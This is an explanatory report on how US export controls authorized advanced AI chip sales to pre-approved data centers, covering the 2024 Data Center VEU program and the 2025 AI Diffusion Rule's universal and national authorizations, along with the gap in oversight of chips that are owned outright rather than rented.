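# Validated end-user authorizations for data centers and the oversight of AI chips sold outright

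## How the United States licenses AI chips, and why owned chips fall outside cloud oversight

Validated end-user authorizations for data centers were standing permissions under US export law that let sellers ship advanced AI chips to data-center owners the US government had approved in advance, without applying for a license for each shipment. In return, the owners took on security duties, filed reports and admitted inspectors. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, opened the first such program, the Data Center Validated End User authorization, on October 2, 2024. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which required a license for these chips worldwide, split that program into two broader versions. Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and in November 2026 BIS removed both the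 rule and the data-center program from the regulations.

The authorizations are part of trade law, but they also matter for AI governance. Researchers and officials who wanted some oversight of the computing power behind advanced AI looked first to the cloud companies that rent it out, since those companies know who their customers are. An organization that buys its own chips does not need a cloud company, so the sale is one of the few points at which a government can ask it for information.

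### Exports, licenses and approved buyers

BIS administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on exporting civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. According to a law-firm overview carried by Mondaq, three kinds of movement can require permission: an export from the United States, a reexport from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer, which gives an item a new user or use within the same foreign country. A chip therefore remains under US jurisdiction after it leaves the United States. For example, a distributor in Dubai who sells servers on to a buyer in Karachi is making a reexport and may need US authorization, even though neither party is American.

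Whether a shipment needs a license depends on the item, the destination, the buyer and the purpose. BIS keeps a list of controlled items, each with a classification number and a reason for control, and the reason determines which countries an item needs a license for. End-use controls also apply, based on what an item will be used for or who will use it. A chip that normally needs no license for a country may still need one if the buyer is on a restricted list.

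Permission to export AI chips comes in several forms. BIS grants a license for particular transactions after the exporter applies, or the reexporter if the goods are already abroad. In chip cases, according to an advisory by the law firm Greenberg Traurig on Mondaq, BIS typically considers the parties involved and the risk that the goods will end up in China or serve advanced AI or military work. A license exception, which is written into the regulations, allows any shipment that meets its terms to go without an application, though some of the exceptions for chips require a notice or a certification to BIS. For a validated end-user (VEU) authorization, a committee with members from the Departments of State, Defense, Energy and Commerce examines a buyer once, and sellers may then ship it the listed items for use at the listed sites. Until October 2024, the VEU program covered only buyers in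 China and India.

The important difference for oversight is that the government learns about a transaction from a license application but about an organization from a VEU application. The VEU application covers who owns the organization, where its sites are, how it guards them, and what dealings it has with governments and militaries.

Greenberg Traurig puts the civil penalty for breaking these rules at about $370,000 per violation or twice the value of the violation, whichever is greater. For a large order of AI servers, the second figure will be far higher. Most violations carry strict liability, so the government does not need to prove intent. A data-center operator also commits a violation if it knowingly buys chips that were exported without the necessary license, even if the chips left the United States long before.

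### Which chips, and which countries

The chips at issue fall mainly under two entries on the control list. Entry 3A090 covers integrated circuits above a performance limit, and 4A090 covers the computers and components that contain them. Related entries ending in ".z" cover products that reach the same performance but that BIS classifies elsewhere.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first based the limit, in October 2022, on a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Companies complained that "operations" had no agreed meaning. BIS's October 2023 rule replaced the measure with total processing performance (TPP), which keeps the basic idea but specifies how to calculate it (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023). One Nvidia H100, the standard chip for AI training when the 2024 program began, has a TPP of about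 15,800, which corresponds to roughly 990 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. That is more than three times the main threshold of 4,800 for chips designed or marketed for data centers.

The October 2022 controls were aimed at China. BIS argued that AI models trained on the controlled chips could improve the design and use of advanced weapons and surveillance systems. It said it was controlling the hardware itself, and not only its military use, because China's policy of fusing military and civilian research had made it much harder to tell which sales were purely civil. This reasoning implies that a seller often cannot know what a buyer will do with the chips.

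In October 2023 BIS widened the map, partly out of concern about evasion through other countries. It used the EAR's country groups, which sort destinations by type of concern. D:1 is the national-security group and D:4 the missile-technology group, while D:5 lists the countries under a US arms embargo. Groups A:5 and A:6 contain allies and other partners. From November 17, 2023, the chips needed a license for any destination in D:1, D:4 or D:5 that was not also in A:5 or A:6. The position when the data-center program opened a year later was roughly this:

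| Destination in October 2024 | License for advanced AI chips | Starting point of BIS's review |
|---|---|---|
| Macau and Country Group D:5, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea | Required | Denial |
| Groups D:1 and D:4, outside D:5, A:5 and A:6; for example Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Vietnam | Required | Approval |
| Other countries; for example Brazil, Malaysia, Singapore | Not required by destination | None |

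The presumption of denial for China and the other D:5 countries also applied to the overseas subsidiaries of companies headquartered there. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips for China and Macau from this presumption to case-by-case review.

The 2024 program applied to the middle row. A company building a data center in Riyadh or Abu Dhabi could expect approval in principle, but its suppliers still had to apply and wait. In the bottom row, BIS did not require licenses for covered shipments to Brazil, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand until November 2026, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026).

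### What a cloud provider can know

All of these controls apply to physical chips, but a company can also use a chip without holding it, by renting time on a server in someone else's building. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, pointed out that Chinese firms could rent the chips they were barred from buying, and that no US rule required cloud companies to verify who their customers were. They proposed a scheme modeled on the "know your customer" rules in banking, which require banks to identify account holders and report suspicious activity. Microsoft had already suggested something similar for AI, and Egan and Heim worked out what such a scheme would need.

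The proposed threshold is measured in computing operations and set at about the amount used to train the leading models of the day. A provider can work out a customer's total without looking at the customer's data, by multiplying the chip-hours it bills by the speed of each chip. Since a model such as GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million to train, few customers would come near the threshold, and those who did would usually have negotiated with a sales team first. Above the threshold, the provider would verify the customer and its ultimate owners, keep records, and report customers who matched a profile set by the government. The provider could also cut off a customer at any moment, which is the main advantage of rentals over chip sales, since nobody can take back an exported chip.

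*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes compute providers as intermediaries between AI developers and regulators, much as airlines check passengers and banks check depositors. In this scheme, a provider secures the systems it houses, keeps records of use, verifies what customers tell the authorities and, in some cases, enforces rules by refusing service. According to the paper, a provider can probably tell from billing and basic technical data whether a large job is training a model or running an existing one, and how much computing it has used. The provider cannot tell what data went into the training, or whether the developer ran a required safety test, unless it gets access to the customer's code and data.

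Providers learn fairly little about their customers this way, and customers can reduce it further. Egan and Heim expected some to split a large project among several accounts or providers, as bank customers split deposits to stay under a $10,000 reporting threshold. Providers could share information to catch this, but antitrust law may limit what competitors can tell one another. Still, even a customer's name, means of payment and number of chip-hours would give a government more information than it had in 2023.

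Commerce tried to write part of this into law. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a proposal published on January 29, 2024, would have required US providers of "infrastructure as a service", meaning rented servers on which customers run their own software, to set up customer identification programs. Providers would have collected at least:

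- each customer's name and address
- the means and source of payment
- email addresses and telephone numbers
- the internet addresses used to reach the account

Providers would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers, and of any foreigner who controlled a customer or owned at least 25 percent of it. American customers would have had to give the same details, but without verification. Providers would also have had to keep the records for two years after an account closed or was last used, certify their programs to Commerce every year, and impose the same duties on foreign resellers of their services.

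Providers would have kept most of this information themselves until investigators requested it. But if a transaction could allow a foreign customer to train a large AI model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks, the provider would have had to report the customer's identity and the existence of the training run to Commerce. The proposal set no numerical threshold for "large"; Commerce was to publish the technical conditions separately and update them.

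The proposal appears never to have become a final rule. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies, lists it as proposed and not enacted, based on a copy collected in March 2025. In January 2025, President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind the proposal, the one that called for the reports on AI training.

### The ownership gap

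Even if Commerce had finished the rule, it would not have covered anyone who owned the hardware. The Bureau of Industry and Security's proposal covers only services in which a customer contracts with a third party for access to machines the customer does not control. A laboratory that buys 5,000 H100s and trains its own model on them has no third party to open an account for it, bill it for chip-hours or refuse it service.

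A regional cloud company that buys chips and rents them out could identify its customers. But Commerce's proposal covered only US providers and the foreign resellers of their services, so it did not apply to a foreign company renting out its own machines in its own country. Commerce even proposed that a foreign subsidiary of a US provider should not count as a US provider. In this report, an owner-operator is an organization outside the major cloud companies that runs its own chips, whether for its own work or for customers.

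Owners often house their servers in a building that belongs to someone else. The landlord supplies space, power and cooling but has no commercial reason to meter what the chips compute, so it may not be a natural substitute for a cloud provider in overseeing their use. Greenberg Traurig observes that data-center operators who only housed their tenants' servers may have assumed that export controls were not a material concern for them.

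Heim and colleagues count large owners who use their computing power internally as compute providers, and argue that a company should not escape oversight by labeling its use "internal". That formally closes the gap, but the company would have to keep records on itself, verify its own statements and cut off its own access, without the independent check that an intermediary provides. Egan and Heim thought that covering in-house computing would probably need new legal authority. They also preferred that developers keep renting, since most cloud providers were American and subject to American rules. A policy built on that preference suits large cloud companies better than anyone who wants to own chips.

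The government has the most control over chips sold outright before they are delivered. A buyer in a country that needs a license cannot lawfully get the chips until BIS agrees, and BIS can first require promises about security, customers and inspections. After delivery, the chips remain subject to the EAR, a resale or change of use may need separate permission, and a buyer that wants more chips next year has reason to comply. Egan and Heim suggested that the threat of withholding chips could eventually bring foreign companies into a know-your-customer scheme. But when a sale needs no license, BIS has no application to attach conditions to, and a sale between two American companies inside the United States is not an export.

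For years, BIS held that its existing rules did not cover the rental of computing power. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes its guidance that a company providing computing capacity is "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". The EAR govern the movement of items, and when a customer in Shanghai rents a server in Kuala Lumpur, the chip stays in Kuala Lumpur. On this reading, nothing controlled has gone to China. BIS began to treat large-scale remote access as a form of diversion only in November 2026, and it did so by requiring a license for the chips going into the data center rather than for the rental itself.

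BIS did not need authority over chip rentals if the owner had already agreed, as a condition of the sale, to limit whom it served and to report on those customers. The data-center authorizations of 2024 and 2025 made this arrangement a standing program. It is unclear whether licensing owners this way can achieve what cloud-provider oversight was meant to achieve, or whether it mainly favors the few large cloud companies best placed to qualify.

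## The 2024 data-center program, from application to shipment

BIS published the rule that created the Data Center VEU in the Federal Register (2024) on October 2, 2024, and it took effect the same day. US export law let BIS issue the rule without the usual public comment period. BIS had invited applications two days earlier in a press release, *Commerce Updates Validated End User (VEU) Program for Eligible Data Centers* (2024), although it was still writing further rules and guidance for the program.

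To illustrate the steps, suppose a company in Abu Dhabi owns one data center, leases a hall in someone else's building, and plans a third site in Riyadh. It rents computing power to Gulf banks, a hospital group and the regional office of a Chinese carmaker. It wants to buy 8,000 Nvidia H100s over two years, in four orders of 2,000. It will place two orders with a server maker in the United States and two with a distributor in Singapore.

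### Who could apply, and where

The authorization was available to data centers in any destination for which advanced AI chips needed a license, except the arms-embargoed countries of Country Group D:5. King & Spalding's *New Data Center Validated End User Program Creates Pathway* (2024) gives ten examples of eligible countries: Egypt, Laos, Moldova, Oman, Pakistan, Qatar, Saudi Arabia, Turkmenistan, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. CNA reported that a US official expected most applicants to come from places such as the Middle East. Operators in Malaysia and Brazil did not need the program because their suppliers did not yet need a license to ship the chips there.

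Data centers in China were never eligible. The newsletter WTTL, in *Data Center Validated End User Program*, put "China and India" above its account and described the program as covering data-center items "destined for China and India". The same account later repeats the D:5 exclusion, which rules China out. The error probably comes from the layout of the rule. BIS put the new program in the same section of the EAR as the older one for China and India, which it renamed the General VEU, and reprinted the older program's list of approved buyers. Most of the buyers on that list had Chinese addresses, and none of the entries was a data center. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Expanding Validated End-User Program to Include AI Data Centers* (2024) and Nixon Peabody's *New data center validated end user authorization* (2024) both reported the exclusion correctly.

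The exclusion applied to the data center's location, not the owner's nationality. The amended section did not bar a company headquartered in China from seeking approval for a data center in Dubai, but its prospects would have been poor because it had to disclose its ownership and any of four departments could block approval. An American cloud company with a building in Riyadh could apply on the same terms as a Saudi firm. BIS set no minimum size.

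An approval could cover any item on the control list, including software and technology, that needed a license for the destination and was "necessary for a data center". BIS left out military goods in the "600 series" and anything it controls for missile-technology or crime-control reasons.

### What the applicant had to disclose

The operator, an exporter, or a reexporter could file the application, according to Paul, Weiss' *US government eases export control restrictions for AI chips*, so the server maker could have applied on behalf of the Abu Dhabi company. The government could also nominate a candidate, which was free to decline.

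Some of the contents were the same as for the older program: the company's names, ownership, subsidiaries and joint ventures, its relationships with governments and militaries, the street address of each site, and a technical description of every item. The company also had to describe its record-keeping and sign a statement accepting the program's rules, including on-site reviews by US officials. For a data center, BIS added these:

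- the reasons the data center needed the controlled items
- a list of current and potential customers, unless a law or some other exceptional circumstance prevented it
- any business or corporate ties to organizations on the Entity List, which names foreign parties that need a license for some or all US goods, or on the Military End-User List
- the physical and network security at each site, and the rules on which employees could enter the building or log in
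- plans for cybersecurity, activity logs, staff vetting and the handling of incidents
- a technology control plan showing how much computing power each use required
- for cloud providers, the standard set-up of the service and the way it managed tenants' identities and access
- the network's design and its service providers
- a plan for managing risks from suppliers
- the company's export-control training and compliance procedures

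The customer list is the sensitive part of the Abu Dhabi company's application. It would have to name the banks, the hospital group and the carmaker, and "potential customers" could include firms the company was still negotiating with. The technology control plan would have to show roughly what share of the 8,000 chips the hospital group's imaging models and the carmaker's driving software each needed. BIS could then compare those figures with the reports on use that approved owners had to send twice a year.

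The customer list and tenant procedures resembled the know-your-customer scheme that Egan and Heim proposed for cloud companies, but they applied to operators that no US cloud rule would have covered. They were also looser than Commerce's January 2024 proposal, which would have made cloud companies verify their foreign customers. The data-center application required a cloud provider to describe its "identity and access management process", which normally means controlling which accounts can use which systems. A company can do that well without knowing who ultimately owns its customer. BIS could ask for more information during the review or make identity checks a condition of approval, but the rule set no minimum standard.

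The rule's requirements also differ between its preamble, in which BIS explains its purposes, and the amended regulations, which carry the legal force. The preamble requires the supplier plan to exclude "prohibited" technology and vendors, while the regulations require it to exclude all equipment of Chinese origin and all Chinese vendors. Taken literally, the regulations cover security cameras and power supplies as well as servers, and an existing data center in the Gulf might need a good deal of refitting to comply. The preamble is stricter about restricted parties, adding several Treasury and State Department sanctions lists to the two Commerce lists named in the regulations. A cautious applicant would have prepared for the stricter version of each requirement.

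### The review and the host government

The End-User Review Committee, a four-department body chaired by Commerce, decided all VEU applications. Its procedures, in BIS's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748*, required a unanimous vote to approve a company or add items to an approval, but only a simple majority to revoke one. If the Defense Department objected to the carmaker on the Abu Dhabi company's customer list, for example, the application would fail at this level. An agency that disagreed with the outcome could escalate the matter to a more senior committee, as it could with a license application.

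The committee had 30 calendar days to decide, starting when all its agencies had the complete application. Time spent waiting for more information from the applicant did not count, so the deadline did little to limit the total time for an application this detailed.

The committee considered the company's record of appropriate use and of compliance with US export controls, its plans for future technology, its relationships with US and foreign companies, and whether officials needed to visit before approval. BIS added a factor for data centers, the applicant's ability to guard against "misuse and diversion of computing resources". This covers the wrong user gaining access to computing power while the chips stay in place, as well as resale of the chips. The committee also considered the host country's own export controls and its support for multilateral export-control regimes.

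In the preamble to the rule in the Federal Register, BIS wrote that the agencies would also consider whether the host country had given the United States assurances about "safe and secure use" of the technology, and that an applicant's national government "will need to engage" the Commerce and State Departments to provide them. But the amended regulations do not mention assurances, and BIS wrote in its press release only that the program "may include" them. King & Spalding, however, advised readers that the host country must provide them.

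King & Spalding's advice was probably safer to follow. Even if no binding text required assurances, each department on the committee had a veto and could refuse to vote for a company whose government had given none. The Abu Dhabi company would depend on talks between the Emirati government and Washington that it could neither start alone nor speed up. The rule left unclear whether an application without assurances counted as complete, so those talks might have to finish before the 30 days began. A government close to the applicant could help with this, but a small private operator might struggle to get its government's attention.

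### The approval letter

If the committee approved the application, BIS sent the company a letter listing the items it could receive and the conditions it had to meet. BIS also added the company, its authorized sites and its eligible items to a public list in the EAR. The list had no column for conditions, so an outsider could have learned who held an approval but not necessarily what conditions came with it.

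BIS intended to tailor the conditions to the risks of each case, and it gave examples. A company might have to:

- put specified physical and network security in place
- deny access to people working for entities or countries of concern
- deny access to anyone working for a party on the Entity List
- admit US officials to check that it was meeting its conditions
- refrain from providing computing power above certain thresholds to entities or countries of concern

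The last example matters most for cloud oversight because it let BIS limit rentals that the agency did not then treat as exports. The hypothetical company's letter might let the carmaker's regional office keep a small allocation but forbid a larger one. BIS did not publish the thresholds, so the company would have learned its own only from the letter.

The rule itself set no ceiling on the number of chips. *US sets new rule that could spur AI chip shipments* (Freifeld 2024, Reuters) reported that, according to a US official, authorizations would limit the quantities and types of technology for each data center. The Abu Dhabi company's letter might therefore allow 8,000 H100s, or 4,000, or a different chip model. A month after the rule, CSET's *Commerce considering country specific chip export caps* relayed a Bloomberg report that caps for whole countries could follow.

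This much discretion let BIS fit the terms to each company, but it also made the program hard to predict. Two operators in the same city could submit similar plans and receive approval for different customers and different numbers of chips, so a company deciding whether to apply would have had little basis for predicting its own terms.

The government could revise, suspend or revoke an approval in whole or in part. BIS treated everything in the application as a continuing statement of fact, and the company had to report any material change promptly, even while its application was pending. A new controlling shareholder would presumably count as a material change, and a large customer missing from the original list might too.

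### From approval to delivery

After approval, any exporter or reexporter could ship to the company without asking BIS about each order. The items, recipient and address had to match the company's entry on the public list. Before its first shipment, each supplier had to obtain a signed certification from the company. In it, the company acknowledged that diverting the items was illegal and agreed to the limits on use, the record-keeping duties and the on-site reviews.

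The supplier also had to notify the company in writing of what it was shipping under the authorization, including each item's control-list classification. They agreed in writing beforehand when notices would arrive, and one notice could cover several shipments. Both had to keep copies. The American server maker and the Singapore distributor would each go through these steps once and could then fill orders as they came in. The distributor, as a reexporter, would also have to report its deliveries to BIS twice a year.

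The company could use the chips only at its "own facility" in an authorized destination. This wording is narrower than the older program's, which also allowed use at a facility "over which the end-user demonstrates effective control". BIS did not explain the omission or define "own". The data center the Abu Dhabi company owns clearly qualifies, but the hall it leases may not, even if the company controls the locks, staff and machines. Many smaller operators lease space instead of building, so a strict reading would have shut out a large part of the market outside the major cloud companies.

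Once the chips had arrived, the owner could move them only to another of its own authorized sites in the same country. It could not sell or transfer them to anyone else under the authorization. Sending chips from the United Arab Emirates to Riyadh would be a reexport and would need specific permission from BIS. Approval in the United Arab Emirates did not cover Saudi Arabia, so to buy chips for Riyadh directly, the company would need authorization for that country too, presumably with assurances from the Saudi government.

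Renting out the computing power was treated differently because the chips stayed in place. The company could serve the banks and the hospital as long as it kept to its conditions and none of the work fell under part 744 of the EAR, which contains the end-use controls, including those on weapons and military uses.

The conditions on an item also lasted only as long as the license requirement for that item. If BIS later stopped requiring a license to send H100s to the United Arab Emirates, or opened a license exception for them, the company would no longer have to meet the conditions on the H100s it already had. It would still have to follow the ordinary export rules, or the terms of the exception, and BIS could still review its past records.

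### The same purchase under individual licenses

Without the program, the Abu Dhabi company could still buy its 8,000 chips. The American server maker and the Singapore distributor would apply for licenses, and BIS would start from a presumption of approval. The two routes would compare roughly like this:

| | Data Center VEU | Individual licenses |
|---|---|---|
| Who applies | The operator, or a supplier on its behalf | Each supplier, for its own sales |
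| What BIS examines first | The company, its sites, security and customers | The particular sale and the parties to it |
| The four orders | All can ship under one approval, within its limits | Each needs a license that covers it |
| Changing suppliers | The new supplier obtains a certification and ships | The new supplier applies for a license |
| Moving chips to the company's other sites in the country | Allowed if the sites are authorized | May need separate permission |

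Authorization would mainly help the operator plan. It would know before signing its third order whether it could lawfully receive the chips, and it could switch to a cheaper supplier without waiting for a new license. In exchange, it would disclose its customer list and security plans to four US departments and accept continuing duties. BIS could also attach conditions to individual licenses, but only one case at a time.

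The government also gives up the chance to see each sale before the chips leave, which it has when a supplier applies for a license. By August 2026, the regulations as CustomsMobile reproduces them required suppliers to attach a purchase order or an equivalent contract to license applications for AI chips. Under the Data Center VEU, the third and fourth orders could reach Abu Dhabi before BIS learned of them from later reports. If the carmaker's share of the computing power had grown suspiciously in the meantime, BIS would have to notice and then suspend the approval, instead of withholding the next license.

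An ordinary license was probably easier for a single order of 2,000 chips. Preparing the program application and obtaining the host government's assurances took about as much work for one order as for ten, so the program made most sense for operators that expected to keep buying.

Participation was voluntary. If the committee rejected an applicant, the refusal created no new license requirement and did not make the company ineligible for ordinary licenses. On paper, this protected rejected applicants, but the same four departments would by then have seen whatever had troubled them in the application. Voluntary participation also limited what BIS could learn, because an operator that did not want to name its customers could stay out of the program and have its suppliers apply for a license for each sale.

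BIS expected only ten additional applications, according to the paperwork estimate published with the rule in the Federal Register. It counted them under an existing approval for export forms that allows 29.4 minutes per submission and 33,133 hours in all, or about 67,600 submissions. Half an hour is plainly not a realistic estimate for assembling a customer list and several security plans, and BIS did not explain how it arrived at ten applications or what period that number covers. The estimate of ten was a forecast, not a cap, but it suggests that BIS had in mind a small group of large or well-connected operators and expected other buyers in these countries to keep using individual licenses.

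## Universal and national authorizations in the AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rewrote the Data Center VEU program three and a half months after creating it. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, appeared in the Federal Register on January 15, 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. The rule required a license for advanced AI chips worldwide and split the Data Center VEU into a universal authorization (UVEU), for companies from the United States and listed allies, and a national authorization (NVEU), for which companies from most other countries could also apply.

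Earlier controls tried to keep even small numbers of chips away from China and a limited set of other countries, while the new rule targeted large numbers of chips almost anywhere. BIS reasoned that training the most advanced AI models requires a large cluster of chips, so a government that decides where the clusters go has some control over where such models are trained. It also cited public reporting that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries where no license was required.

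The rule also required a license for the weights of the most advanced closed AI models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. BIS tied this requirement to some of the same security standards as the data-center authorizations.

### A license for every country, with exceptions

A supplier could meet the worldwide requirement by using a license exception, shipping to an authorized buyer or applying for an ordinary license. The available options depended on where the chips were going and where the buyer had its headquarters.

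The widest exception was for allies. BIS listed 18 places alongside the United States: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. A buyer located in this group could receive any number of chips without a license if its own headquarters and its ultimate parent's headquarters were also in the group. A French company could therefore use the exception for a data center in Germany but not for one in Poland, which BIS left off the list. An Emirati company could not use it for a data center in Germany.

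The buyer had to sign a one-time certification promising not to pass the chips to companies outside its group. It also had to promise not to rent such companies the computing power to train a model subject to the new weights control, which covered models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations. Suppliers had to send the certification to BIS only for buyers whose purchases reached 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s at roughly 15,800 TPP each.

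A second exception allowed small purchases nearly everywhere outside Macau and Country Group D:5. A buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP in a calendar year, or about 1,700 H100s. The regulations defined the buyer as the ultimate parent company, so subsidiaries in different countries shared one allowance. The supplier had to ship directly, not through a distributor, obtain a statement that the buyer was still under the limit, and send BIS a copy within 30 days. It also had to notify BIS before any single shipment that reached 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100s.

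Buyers that needed more and had no authorization depended on a country allocation. For each country outside the allied group and Country Group D:5, BIS would presume approval of license applications until the country's total for 2025 through 2027 reached 790 million TPP, about 50,000 H100s. After that it would refuse them. BIS could raise a country's allocation by up to 100 percent if its government gave security assurances, but no country was listed as having done so when the rule came out. Every application needed a purchase order or an equivalent contract, and BIS planned to publish running totals. Purchases under the small-purchase exception would not count toward the allocation, which covered only licensed chips.

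These terms were tighter than the 2024 ones for the Abu Dhabi company in the earlier example. Each of its orders, for 2,000 H100s, was too large for the small-purchase exception, which the Singapore distributor could not have used anyway. The company's suppliers could still have applied for licenses, but its 8,000 chips would have taken up about 16 percent of what all unauthorized buyers in the United Arab Emirates together could receive in three years. If a competitor ordered first, there might be nothing left. With an authorization, the company would not have had to compete for the country's allocation, because chips bought under one did not count against it.

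BIS opened no new route for China and the other D:5 countries, or for companies headquartered there.

### Who had to hold an authorization

The 2024 program left unclear who should apply when several companies share a data center. In the new rule, BIS recognized that different parties might own the building, guard it, own the chips, secure the network and use the computing power. It assigned the duties as follows:

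| Role | What the January 2025 rule required |
|---|---|
| Owner of the chips | Applies for and holds the authorization |
| Operator of the chips, if a different company | Holds an authorization of its own |
| Owner of the building, or provider of physical or network security | No authorization, but the applicant names it to BIS and obtains its signed assurances on any guideline the applicant cannot certify alone |
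| Customer using the computing power | No authorization, but a national applicant lists its current and potential customers |

This largely resolved the doubt about the Abu Dhabi company's leased hall. The regulations still allowed use only at the holder's "own facility", the phrase that had caused the doubt in 2024. But BIS now said that the owner of the chips should apply, and it described data centers in which another party owns the building. Leasing its space was therefore very unlikely to disqualify a company by itself.

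The operator requirement also limited whom a chip owner could hire. Under the universal route, the regulations required an operator to hold a universal authorization itself, which a Brazilian company with a Brazilian parent could not get. A US company that owned chips in São Paulo could not have hired such a firm to run them under this route. It would have had to run the site itself, find an operator from the allied group that held a universal authorization, or switch to national authorizations for itself and the Brazilian firm. The preamble is looser and requires only that both companies hold "a VEU authorization".

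The amended section did not define "operator" either. A customer that rents whole servers and installs its own software controls most of what the chips do. BIS presumably did not mean to treat such a customer as an operator, but a cautious owner would have wanted written confirmation.

### The headquarters test

A company could apply for universal status if either it or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in the allied group. This is easier to meet than the test in the allied exception, which requires both. A cloud company with its headquarters in Dublin and its ultimate parent in Abu Dhabi would fail the exception's test, but on the wording of the rule it could apply for universal status. BIS would still have seen the ownership in the application.

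The holder of a universal authorization could build data centers anywhere outside Macau and Country Group D:5. It had to notify BIS 180 days before the first shipment to a new data center, but it did not need a new approval for each country. BIS committed to deciding complete applications within 30 days "as appropriate", and it could attach no conditions to the original approval beyond a published set of guidelines. This removed much of the uncertainty of 2024, when each approval letter could contain different terms.

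National status required a separate authorization for each country. BIS could add location-specific conditions, and the US government could first ask the host government for assurances. The applicant also had to show how it would verify that its chips had not left the country, for example by measuring how long signals took to travel between the chips and secure servers nearby. The Abu Dhabi company would have needed one authorization for the United Arab Emirates and another for Saudi Arabia. With both, it could apparently have moved chips between its two authorized sites without further approval, which the 2024 program did not allow.

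### The limits on a universal holder's fleet

Universal holders had no fixed ceiling on the number of chips. The limits were shares of each company's own fleet. Let F be the combined TPP of all the advanced AI chips that a company, its parents and its subsidiaries own anywhere in the world. The preamble sets these limits:

- chips in all countries outside the allied group: no more than 0.25 × F
- chips in any one of those countries: no more than 0.07 × F
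- for a company headquartered in the United States, chips in all foreign countries, allies included: no more than 0.50 × F

The third limit required a US company to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States. Only chips a company owns count toward its fleet, F, so an AI laboratory that rents most of its computing power has a small fleet for this purpose, however much it uses. BIS gave no calculation for these percentages in the preamble.

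A company can use its full 7 percent allowance in at most three countries, because a fourth would bring the total to 28 percent, over the 25 percent limit. Filling three allowances leaves 4 percent for all other countries. A US company that places its full 25 percent outside the allied group can place at most another 25 percent in allied countries abroad. If it already has half its fleet in those allied countries, it cannot place any chips outside the group.

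F, the company's total fleet, also grows as the company builds abroad, so under a 25 percent limit it needs three chips inside the allied group for every chip outside it. For every chip in a single country outside the group, it needs about 13 elsewhere. A company that wanted 5,000 H100s in Brazil would need a fleet of about 71,400. A new German cloud company with no chips at home could not use a universal authorization to open its first data center in Brazil.

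The table applies the limits to a company with the equivalent of 1,000,000 H100s and one with 20,000, and compares the results with the small-purchase exception.

| | Fleet of 1,000,000 | Fleet of 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| All countries outside the allied group (25%) | 250,000 | 5,000 |
| Any one such country (7%) | 70,000 | 1,400 |
| Minimum in the United States, for a US company | 500,000 | 10,000 |
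| Small-purchase exception, per year and corporate group | About 1,700 | About 1,700 |

The larger company could build a substantial data center in each of three countries, but the smaller one could install only 1,400 chips in any one of them, about 300 fewer than it could have bought in a single year without an authorization. The 7 percent limit is lower than the yearly exception for any company with a fleet of fewer than about 24,300 H100s.

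For the smaller company, a universal authorization became less attractive relative to the exception over time, because the exception renewed every January while the 7 percent limit applied to everything installed. Under the exception, it could have bought about 5,100 chips for one country across 2025, 2026 and 2027. But the exception covered the whole corporate group, so a company that used it all in Brazil had nothing left for India that year. Under a universal authorization, it could have put 1,400 chips in each country.

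A company with a universal authorization probably could not have used the exception to exceed the authorization's limits. The preamble applies those limits to all the computing power a holder transfers or installs, whichever permission it used to buy the chips. If the smaller company held a universal authorization and used the exception to place 1,700 of its 20,000 chips in Brazil, Brazil's share would be 8.5 percent, which is over the limit.

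Universal status could also restrict a US company in countries where it could otherwise build freely. A company could use the allied exception to put 60 percent of its chips in Norway, but once it had universal status it had to keep at least half in the United States. The authorization made sense for companies that wanted to build in many countries outside the allied group and already had most of their chips in the United States.

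### The national ceilings

For national holders BIS set a ceiling in absolute numbers. It applied to each company in each country and rose by quarter:

| Period | Ceiling in TPP | Approximate H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, first quarter | 633,000,000 | 40,000 |
| 2025, second quarter | 949,500,000 | 60,000 |
| 2025, third quarter | 1,266,000,000 | 80,000 |
| 2025, fourth quarter | 1,582,500,000 | 100,000 |
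| 2026, first quarter | 1,899,000,000 | 120,000 |
| 2026, second quarter | 2,690,250,000 | 170,000 |
| 2026, third quarter | 3,481,500,000 | 220,000 |
| 2026, fourth quarter | 4,272,750,000 | 270,000 |
| 2027, all quarters | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 |

These limits applied to the total number of chips installed, not to each quarter's additions. A company with 100,000 H100s in the United Arab Emirates at the end of 2025 could have added 20,000 in the next quarter. Chips that broke, or that the company moved elsewhere or resold, no longer counted toward the total. Several holders of national authorizations could operate in the same country, each with its own ceiling.

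BIS wrote that it had based the ceilings on the size of the clusters needed to train the largest models and set them about 12 months, or one generation, behind. If BIS's forecast of cluster sizes held, a national holder could have trained a model roughly as good as the best of the year before. But the rule set a separate ceiling for each country and no total across countries, so a company with authorizations in five countries could have owned five times as much computing power. Its clusters would have been harder to combine for one training run because they were in different places.

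The rule allowed authorized buyers far more chips than unauthorized buyers from the start. In the first quarter of 2025, one holder of a national authorization could have installed 40,000 H100s, while all the unauthorized buyers in the same country together could have licensed about 50,000 over three years. By 2027, a single holder's limit would have been more than six times that shared allocation. BIS said it wanted the allocations to push companies to meet the conditions for an authorization.

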